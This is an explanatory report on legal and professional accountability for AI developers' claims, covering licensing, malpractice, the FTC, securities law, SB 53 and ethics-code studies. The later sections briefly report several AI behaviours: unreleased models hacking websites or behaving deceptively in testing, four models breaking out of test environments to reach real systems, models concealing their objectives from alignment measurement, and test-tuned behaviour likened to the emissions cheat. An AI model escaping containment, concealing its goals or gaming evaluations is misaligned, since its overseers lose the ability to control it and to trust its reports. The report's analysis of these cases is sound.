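Laplante argued against licensing as late as 2005, but changed his mind partly after reading a history of medical licensing, which had gone through similar turmoil. In his view, the only engineers who need a licence are the very small share whose systems could endanger the public and who sell their services directly to it. Most mechanical and electrical engineers don't have a licence either. This narrow scope answers the fear that every programmer would have to study thermodynamics. The medical history also weakens ACM's argument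 that the field is too immature for licensing, since states licensed doctors long before medicine could promise reliable cures. A licence can require care and honesty about what is unknown without guaranteeing the result. But Laplante's version would leave out nearly everyone who writes launch posts, because they work for the company that makes the product.

### Alberta's dispute over a job title

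Canadian provinces also protect the title "engineer". Alberta's regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), sought an injunction to stop Getty Images, which operated in the province as iStock, and the software company Jobber from calling unlicensed staff "software engineers". The court refused on 9 November 2023. According to Mondaq's *Software engineer an industry norm or a professional designation*, the judge found that the employees were not practising engineering and that the companies were using the title in line with industry norms.

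The province then changed the law so that, since 7 December 2023, people can use the title "software engineer" without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Eye on Regulation*. Engineers Canada, which represents the profession nationally, had urged the premier to reconsider, arguing that the change would undermine public trust and safety (Global News' *Engineers Canada urges Alberta to reconsider change to rules around engineer title*).

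APEGA appealed, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed the case as moot. According to APEGA (2024), the court also concluded that some of the first judge's broader comments set no precedent, and "software engineer" is the only exempt title. If so, an Albertan could be barred from using the title "machine-learning engineer" but not "software engineer", although the amendments let a minister add related titles to the exemption by regulation.

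The Alberta dispute did not concern the companies' products or their claims about them. A rule about titles can help customers recognise who answers to a regulator, but an employer can avoid it by changing its employees' job titles. Alberta's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether licensing would make AI claims more honest.

### Chartered status and the Horizon affair

In the United Kingdom anyone may call themselves an engineer, but the law protects chartered status, which professional institutions award to members who meet their standards of education and experience. BCS can award the title Chartered IT Professional and nominate qualified members for registration as Chartered Engineers. It can discipline a member, who might lose the title but could still write software. Chartered status is more demanding than ACM membership but gives the institution no more control over who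 does the work.

The institutions can still provide useful rules. ICE's new code gives civil engineers specific guidance on staying accountable when they use AI tools. A chartered engineer who uses an AI model to design a bridge may now have clearer professional duties concerning that model than the people who trained it do.

The Post Office scandal tested British computing's professional bodies more severely than any AI case has so far. Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to Post Office branches. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran the branches in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that the software had contained bugs that could make money appear to be missing.

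Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence about the system's reliability, including at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who was jailed while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and breached his duties as an expert witness. Jenkins told a public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained those duties to him, and he denied trying to mislead the courts.

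No computing body appears to have announced a disciplinary case over this evidence. BCS called in 2021 for a review of the legal presumption that computers work correctly, and later argued for stronger professional standards in IT. By comparison, the body that regulates solicitors in England and Wales opened investigations into more than 20 solicitors and firms, but put most of them on hold to wait for the inquiry.

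The case does not show that BCS could have prevented the convictions, since BCS can act only against its own members and Fujitsu had the error records. But branch managers had publicly disputed the software's reliability for years, and their own lawsuit exposed the faults. If professional discipline played no visible part in a case with such serious consequences and an engineer's sworn statements at its centre, an exaggerated benchmark score is unlikely to lead to it.

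### Why courts rejected "computer malpractice"

Courts can also impose a professional standard, whether or not a licence exists. To win an ordinary negligence claim, a person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, broke it, and so caused them harm. In a malpractice claim, which alleges negligence by a professional, the court compares the defendant's conduct with the care that competent members of the profession customarily take. This comparison usually requires expert witnesses.

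The leading case against applying malpractice law to computing is *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992). In 1985 the hospital agreed to pay a software company more than $20,000 a month for a billing system that turned out to have many defects. When the hospital stopped paying, the company sued, and the hospital counterclaimed for malpractice, among other things. A federal court in New Jersey, applying New York law, threw out the malpractice claim.

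The court relied on an earlier New York definition of a profession, which includes extensive formal training, a licence, a code of ethics stricter than the standards of the marketplace, discipline for breaking that code, and a duty to put social responsibility before financial reward. The court reasoned that clients trust professionals more than ordinary sellers because of these higher standards, and that without them "such trust is unwarranted".

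The SE Code, which did not exist in 1992, has clauses on honesty and the public interest that would help meet part of this definition. But the code could not create a licence, and nobody seems to discipline engineers under it. ACM insisted in 2002 that a field "does not need licensing to be a profession". That may be true in the sociological sense, but in New York the lack of a licence makes it harder to sue a software engineer as a professional.

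*Computer Malpractice Actions*, a survey by the law firm BIPC, found that most jurisdictions that had considered computer malpractice claims rejected them, but it described some exceptions. In 1984 a federal court in Ohio saw no need for a new kind of malpractice, reasoning that people in the computer industry must take ordinary care, just as electricians and plumbers must. In 1986 an Indiana court held that a computer consultant had implicitly promised the skill of a well-informed member of the trade. Even so, *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* concluded in 2021 that courts had consistently excluded software developers from the occupations that the law treats as professions.

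The hospital lost its malpractice claim, but part of its contract claim went forward. Whether a claim counts as malpractice matters most when the only loss is money. The economic loss doctrine generally stops people from recovering purely financial losses through negligence claims, and malpractice claims are one exception. If Larkspur's advice had physically injured a patient, the doctrine would not have barred the patient from suing for ordinary negligence.

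*Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a "reasonable AI developer" standard, points out that American negligence law already holds people with superior skill to a matching level of care. A specialist in model evaluation therefore doesn't meet the standard of ordinary care just by being as careful as a member of the public would have been.

### Would a professional standard be stricter?

A professional standard might be more lenient than ordinary negligence. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) asks whether the law should judge people who build AI models by customary care, as it judges doctors. Under that standard, the profession largely decides what counts as careful. If most developers report their best run, an engineer who did the same could call experts to testify that this was normal. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could still find the whole industry careless.

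English law has a partial safeguard. Under the *Bolam* test, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts, but the practice must withstand logical scrutiny. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that AI developers could defend themselves by showing that they followed industry standards and voluntary ethics guides. Presenting the best of several scores as typical would probably fail that scrutiny, since it is hard to think of a reason for it other than making the product look better.

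### The SE Code as evidence of care

Suppose a patient follows one of Larkspur's dangerous answers, is injured and sues. The patient's lawyer could call an experienced engineer to testify that the SE Code describes what careful developers do, and that 400 home-made questions were not the "adequate testing" of clause 3.10. Courts often consider an industry's written standards as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. The defence would reply that the clause sets no number of tests and that few AI companies have ever adopted the code. Both points are true, so a jury might well give the code little weight. The code would be more persuasive alongside a specific standard for testing medical software.

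The evidence would be much stronger if the company had promised to follow the code. In a 1989 case in the BIPC survey, a client successfully sued the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney for choosing an unsuitable computer system. The appeals court relied mainly on the firm's failure to follow its own internal procedures, which incorporated the accountants' professional standards. A developer that writes the SE Code into its engineering handbook may give future opponents a similar argument. Some company lawyers will see that as a reason not to adopt the code, though following the handbook would also be good evidence for the defence.

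The more natural lawsuit over a misleading claim is for negligent misrepresentation. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), this requires that a business supplied false information to guide someone else, failed to take reasonable care over it, and caused a loss to a person who justifiably relied on it. Clause 6.07 could help to show what reasonable care requires. Whether reliance was justified depends partly on what the company disclosed. If Larkspur's developer tells doctors how uncertain its answers are and what it tested, a doctor who follows a plainly unreasonable answer without checking may bear much of the responsibility. Such disclosure therefore protects the company as well as the patient. Not every customer can sue on this basis, however. Staten Island Hospital conceded that its own negligent misrepresentation claim could not succeed under New York law.

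### Do lawsuits name individual engineers?

An employee who carelessly injures someone can be personally liable in most of the United States, but the employer is normally liable too and has far more money, so lawyers have little reason to sue an individual evaluator. No court appears to have held an individual engineer liable in 2025 or 2026 for a statement about an AI system's abilities or safety.

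The closest cases are lawsuits over the suicides of young people who used chatbots. A Florida mother who sued Character Technologies in 2024 also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who were engineers before they were executives. A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on what care the founders owed. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and unidentified employees who they alleged had taken part in decisions to cut safety testing short. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death.

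Lawyers often include allegations against unnamed people so that they can add defendants later, so engineers have little reason to read much into this one. But clause 1.03 of the SE Code would support the theory behind it, that people who approved a release without adequate tests share the blame for the harm it caused.

### Should states license AI developers or evaluators?

Politicians and executives who talk about licensing AI usually mean licensing companies or models. Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that a new agency should license systems above a certain level of capability. Such a licence could stop a dangerous release, but it wouldn't make any individual engineer accountable for a claim in the system card. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, came closer to regulating people. It proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also collect reports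 of their misconduct.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives reasons to doubt that AI development can work like medicine. Developers have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first, and they come from many disciplines with different norms. He describes the ACM and IEEE codes as short and theoretical, with little specific guidance. Large teams build the systems, so people can rarely trace a problem to one member. This last difficulty may be the easiest to solve, because a hotel also has many designers, and Missouri made one named engineer responsible through a seal.

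A more recent objection is that AI is making professional judgment less scarce. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) asks what a licence certifies when AI did the work that the licence holder signed. Its alternatives include narrow credentials for particular AI-assisted tasks and a credential that would make its holder strictly liable for any AI output they signed. A strictly liable holder would have to pay for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution, which few salaried evaluators could afford without insurance or their employer's backing. Still, the proposal identifies something a human signer adds to a safety report drafted by a model, namely a licence that can be taken away.

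Professions also use their rules to protect themselves. NSPE's code once prohibited competitive bidding, which kept engineers' fees up, until US courts found in the 1970s that the ban broke antitrust law. A board dominated by the largest AI developers could set requirements that only their own staff could easily meet. The board might also move too slowly. Fifteen years passed between Texas's first software licence and the first national exam, and an exam on evaluating language models could be out of date by the time it was introduced.

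A licence also would not protect an engineer from an employer's retaliation. In an old ethics opinion, NSPE decided that a supervisor had broken the code by threatening to fire an engineer for campaigning against shoddy products. But it warned that the code "will not rescue" the engineer if the employer punished him, because it applied to engineers and not to companies.

These objections are convincing against a general licence for everyone who trains models, but weaker against a licence only for the person who signs the safety claims of a frontier developer or of a medical product like Larkspur. Such a licence would affect few people and wouldn't need an exam in thermodynamics. A board could judge whether the signer had a basis for the assurance, as Missouri's commission did with Duncan. As in Missouri, the signer could disclaim in writing any section they had not checked. The law would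 also have to give the signer a right to see every test run, since the employer controls the logs.

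## Which laws govern what an AI company says about its systems?

No US state requires a named engineer to sign an AI developer's safety claims, but several laws apply to those claims. Nearly all of these laws hold the company responsible rather than its engineers. They also allow some statements that the SE Code prohibits.

### Deceptive claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but doesn't define "deceptive". The test comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to a congressional committee. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people do or decide about a product (FTC, 2016). Leaving something out can also be deceptive.

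The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It is enough that a significant minority of reasonable consumers would misunderstand the claim. The rule is therefore closer to clause 6.07, which is about how a claim might reasonably look, than to a ban on lying.

When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Larkspur's audience is doctors, who might guess that a score on "clinical questions" comes from an exam but can't know that three other runs scored lower. The company's best defence would be that the difference isn't material, because Larkspur's average also beat both rivals. That defence wouldn't work for "safe answers 99% of the time", since few doctors would ignore safety when choosing a medical assistant.

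### Evidence before publication

An advertiser also needs evidence for any objective claim before making it. The FTC adopted this substantiation policy and its test for deception in the 1980s, according to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*. A company that advertises a guessed figure breaks the rule even if it later proves the figure right.

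The FTC's policy requires a "reasonable basis" for a claim. How much evidence is needed depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, such as a clinical trial, the company must have at least that.

The reference to experts gives engineers some influence over what the law requires of their employers. They wouldn't need a licence or a disciplinary panel to use it, though they would need to agree on a specific standard. The SE Code's "adequate testing" is too general to help the FTC much. But if evaluators widely agreed that a published score should be the average of all runs, the FTC could cite that agreement against a company that published only its best run.

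### Puffery

The law tolerates puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers won't take it as fact. "The world's most reliable medical assistant" might qualify if it stood alone, but Clause 6.07 would still forbid it as vacuous. The usual justification for tolerating puffery is that nobody relies on it, so it does little harm. That is more convincing for coffee than for medical software, because buyers can judge coffee by tasting it but can't easily check whether a model is reliable.

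Puffery can lose its protection when it appears beside factual claims. In 2000 a federal appeals court found that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but misleading when used with advertisements comparing the company's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the slogan affected what people bought. It had sued under the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue over a competitor's false advertising but doesn't let consumers sue.

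The Larkspur sentence puts "most reliable" directly before two percentages, so readers could reasonably take it as a ranking based on tests. One of the two rivals could sue on that basis.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI model had written a text. According to the FTC (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss" (FTC announcement, April 2025). *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) reports that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing.

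A tool that is right 53% of the time has practically no chance of getting 98 out of 100 texts right, so luck in testing can't explain the gap. The choice of texts is the more likely explanation. Workado had said it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. The 98% figure might have been accurate for academic papers. If so, the claim had the same fault as Larkspur's "clinical questions", because it applied a result from one kind of material to all kinds.

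The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*. Under the order, Workado may advertise how well its detectors work only if the claim isn't misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. Workado must keep that evidence and file compliance reports. It also had to email customers a letter, which CyberScoop quotes: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing.

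The order included no fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order. The case also left unclear how much evidence a company needs to support an AI claim. The law firm Crowell, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), expected "competent and reliable evidence" to include information about the model's training and testing, but noted that the standard was still developing.

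The FTC acted against the company and not its engineers. It can sue individuals who took part directly in a deception or had the authority to control it, though it usually sues owners and executives. In principle, it could sue an evaluator who knowingly picked a misleading score for an advertisement, but there doesn't appear to be such a case in AI.

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so misled customers have to use other laws, such as their state's. Section 5 also covers only commercial speech, which clearly includes a launch post. A system card is less certain because it reads like a research report, but a court would probably treat at least some of it as commercial, since it names a product, describes its qualities and helps to sell it.

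### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating the largest AI developers. It began the investigation in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House.

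On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request similar to a subpoena. The demands run to more than 50 pages and followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). They cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC can use these documents to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. An engineer's written objection to a launch post could be among them, which is another reason to make the objection specific.

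The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day Anthropic published its plans to sell shares. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also sent demands to individuals at other AI companies but didn't name them. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this.

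The FTC doesn't appear to have filed a complaint against either company by early December 2026. Even if it finds serious security failures, it will need more than those failures to prove deception. It will have to identify a statement or omission that misled customers. (It could also call a practice unfair, which requires substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid.)

State governments have gone further. Eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states rely on consumer-protection laws like the one Texas used against Pieces Technologies. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune,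 *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). State laws often allow fines for a first offence, and many also let customers sue, so a misleading safety claim may cost a company more in a state court than before the FTC.

### Misleading investors

A launch post that misleads customers can also mislead investors. US securities law forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with a sale of shares, and it applies to private companies raising money as well as listed ones.

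Presto Automation, a Nasdaq-listed company, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, when people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Presto also hadn't disclosed that another company owned the speech technology for a time. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

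An engineer could have corrected the claim by giving the share of orders that the system completed alone, but the law would rarely have punished an engineer for leaving that figure out. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that only the person or company with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it, so someone who drafts a statement for the chief executive usually doesn't "make" it. Most private fraud claims also require intent or recklessness, though the SEC can bring some cases for negligence alone.

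Engineers who knowingly help with a fraud have less protection. The SEC can pursue people who knowingly or recklessly assist one, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that someone who sends out another person's false statement with intent to defraud can be liable. An evaluator who invents a score for an investor presentation would face serious legal risk, but one who carelessly supplies the best of four scores probably wouldn't.

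### What changes when a developer goes public

Securities law is much stricter about the document a company files to sell shares to the public for the first time. In the United States this is a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. It contains the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June and filed publicly on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026).

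The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Telling investors that it has is a crime. SEC staff review such documents and ask for changes, but they don't test the company's models.

If a registration statement contains a materially false or misleading statement, investors can sue without proving that anyone intended it. The company can almost never defend itself by showing that it was careful, but its directors, the executives who signed, and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. The statute also imposes liability on any "accountant, engineer, or appraiser" who consented to be named as having prepared or certified part of the document. That could include an ML evaluator, but only for the part they certified.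 A developer can keep its evaluators clear of this liability by describing its tests without naming anyone, and the evaluators have good reason to prefer that.

Forecasts and opinions are riskier here too. The statute usually protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. The Supreme Court explained in 2015 that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that view. If a company says "we believe our safeguards are effective", for example, readers will assume that somebody tested them. The SE Code's "well-founded belief" rests on much the same idea.

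These rules give companies a strong reason to disclose bad news. Anthropic's prospectus described four models that had broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company hadn't disclosed these failures before. They happened because an error during testing with an outside partner left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

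Some readers still thought the filing understated the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it said little about the risks to everyone else. This second complaint is really about the law, which requires a prospectus to cover what matters to investors. Harm to the public matters for that purpose mainly if it could lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales.

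A company must also keep the offering document accurate until the sale. Anthropic's amended filing in early November added text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and in a later amendment the company reported that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic completed the offering that month, raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). As a listed company, it must now file regular reports. Shareholders could also sue over a misleading launch post if the claim was important enough to affect the share price.

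### SB 53's ban on false safety claims

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and also regulates what frontier developers say. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

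Under California's frontier model disclosure law, a frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and must not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented it or comply with it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the ban and the law's reporting duties.

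The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless developer isn't exempt. Test results would be the natural way to show that a claim was reasonable. ZwillGen notes that developers can also leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes some dangers that a safety claim might mention. For example, it excludes information that a model provides but that people can already get elsewhere in a similar form, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Larkspur's dangerous answers are also outside the act. If a developer trains a very capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the ban on misleading statements about its "frontier models" may not cover that model.

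Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek them (Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*). The penalty clause omits smaller frontier developers, although the ban applies to them too. The state also can't use the clause to fine an individual engineer. The fines are small for these companies. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the revenue Rijo reports. A public finding that a developer had lied about catastrophic risk would probably cost it more than the fine.

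A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban would lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since any statement might turn out to be misleading. That may happen in interviews, but large developers can't stay silent altogether. They have to publish risk assessments when they release a model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

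The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI argued that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. If the wording allowed both readings, a court might find OpenAI's statements about compliance reasonable. The attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case under the act over this or any other statement.

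Federal law doesn't appear to have displaced SB 53. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress could override SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a national law should do more than SB 53, for example by letting agencies set safety standards.

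### New York and the European Union

That group preferred New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. From January 2027, the state's attorney general can sue large frontier developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act penalises companies and doesn't cover ordinary capability claims.

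In the European Union, consumer law covers most advertising. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits claims that are likely to mislead the average consumer into a purchase they wouldn't otherwise have made. Courts and authorities can require a company to prove its factual claims. Like American law, the directive permits exaggerations that nobody would take literally. Its definition of a "trader" includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf, which might cover an employee, though each country sets its own penalties. A separate directive covers advertising to businesses, such as doctors' offices. Larkspur would probably also count as a medical device, and EU law forbids misleading claims about a device's safety or performance.

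The EU's AI Act mainly covers what developers tell regulators. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying misleading information in response to a formal request. The same false statement in a launch post would usually fall under consumer law.

### The SE Code beside the laws

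| Source of the duty | Whose statements | Type of claim | Proof needed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE Code | Engineers and the people who manage them | Any statement about software, including vague praise | The engineer needs adequate tests and a well-founded belief | None of its own |
| FTC Act | Companies, and individuals who take part in or control the deception | Material claims to buyers, but not puffery | The company needs a reasonable basis beforehand. The FTC needn't prove intent | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |
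| Securities fraud rules | Whoever has final authority over the statement, and some who knowingly help | Material claims connected with a sale of shares | Usually intent or recklessness, but carelessness is enough in some SEC cases | Damages, fines, or prison in criminal cases |
| Rules on registration statements | The company, directors, signers, banks and named experts | Material claims in the filing | Investors must show that the claim was misleading, but needn't prove intent | Damages |
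| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, and large developers' compliance with their frameworks | The state must show that the claim was materially misleading. Reasonable good-faith statements are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks | The state must show that the statement was false or misleading | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
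| EU consumer law | Traders and people acting for them | Claims that could affect a consumer's purchase | The trader may have to prove factual claims | Varies by country |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Information that regulators formally request | The Commission must find intent or negligence | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

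## Can the Code change conduct inside an AI company without enforcement?

The SE Code carries no penalty of its own, so it matters inside a company only if it changes how engineers or managers behave. Researchers have tested whether the ACM Code has this effect, and the result was discouraging.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a study of 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM Code was the backbone, saw a short version of it, and had a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas and, for each, chose between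 two actions or said they were unsure. Seven came from questions developers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of corporate codes.

Among both students and professionals, those who had seen the ACM Code did not answer any of the 11 dilemmas significantly differently from those who had not. In a scenario about honesty to a customer, 51% of the professionals with the code and 48% of those without it chose the same option.

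Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official test and cut its pollution only then. It is the nearest of the 11 to a misleading benchmark score, because a model tuned for a test also performs better for its judges than for its users. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. (The results table labels the options only A and B, but the paper's other figures for students leave just one possible reading.)

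### What the experiment can't settle

The control group had also read about "strong ethical standards", so the experiment measured what the ACM Code adds to a general appeal to ethics. It can't show how either would compare with a company saying nothing about ethics.

The groups were also small. On the honesty scenario, the professionals' answers are consistent with the code having any effect from making that choice 16 percentage points less common to making it 22 points more common. The researchers would have needed about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change, and more to account for testing 11 scenarios. A code that changed the mind of one engineer in ten would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

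McNamara and colleagues acknowledged measuring intentions, not conduct. They had little choice, because the people they interviewed in a pilot were reluctant to discuss their own dilemmas. But a person filling in a questionnaire has no manager waiting for an answer and no colleagues to consult. The code's defenders expect engineers to show it to others and cite it in arguments, and participants couldn't do either. Participants also read the ACM Code, not the more specific clauses of the SE Code.

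The experiment is good evidence that simply giving developers a code doesn't have a large effect on what they do. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. Results from outside computing are more mixed, and McNamara and colleagues list several studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain the difference. It found no discernible effect from merely having a code, but it did find one where organisations enforced the code and made it part of their culture. Companies that enforce a code may also be more careful in other ways, so enforcement may not explain the whole effect.

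In a more hopeful result from the 2018 experiment, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics. An AI company could still easily show new evaluators the Llama 4 leaderboard episode alongside clause 6.07 and see whether their drafts improve.

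### Deadlines and investors

A more recent survey of software developers, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), asked whether other priorities interfered with ethical considerations. Of the 22 respondents who put meeting deadlines first, 14 said yes, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Developers who prioritized high quality reported significantly less interference. These groups are small, their answers are self-reported, and the survey was not specific to AI. But Larkspur's engineer, who has until the end of the day to approve the announcement, faces the same pressure they describe.

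The survey also suggests that some developers lack the information they need to object. About three-quarters usually understood how their code fitted into the product, but only about a third said it was always clear how the code affected users. An evaluator who doesn't know that a score will appear in an advertisement to doctors has no reason to mention that the questions came from an exam.

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that some decisions, such as whether to build a product at all, belong to the business and not to its developers. For the decisions that engineers do control, it recommends ethical deliberation over relying on a code. That seems right for a launch post. Twenty minutes discussing what a doctor would conclude from "91% on clinical questions" would probably do more good than rereading clause 6.07. The clause still helps by giving the discussion a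 question to answer and keeping it from becoming a debate about whose values should win.

### Does AI development lack what makes medical ethics work?

Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine and finds four things missing.

Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to serve the patient's interests, whereas a private AI company and its staff owe their main duties to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and the profession revised its standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men's syphilis untreated. AI developers have no such shared record of failures and the rules that followed.

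The third difference is that medicine has tested methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees and professional boards decide hard cases, and their decisions guide later ones. In AI, each developer has to work out what a word like "fairness" requires, and two developers can agree on the principle while building incompatible systems. Finally, doctors face malpractice suits and the loss of their licence, whereas a computing society can at most expel a member. A company that signs up to a code it can't be punished for breaking gives up nothing and may improve its reputation.

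The argument is strong for contested values but weaker for the honesty of public claims. People with very different politics can agree that it is misleading to present the best of four scores as typical. Methods for testing such a claim also exist, including confidence intervals and the publication of every run. Engineers don't need a patient to know whom the claim would mislead. The fourth difference is the most damaging here, because a company may know what an honest claim would look like and still prefer a misleading one.

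Mittelstadt also objects to asking so much of individuals. He considers it unacceptable for users to have to rely on developers' personal convictions, and he wants an ethics of AI businesses as well as of professionals. His objection is a reason to build the SE Code's duties into company procedures rather than drop them.

### Who pays for restraint?

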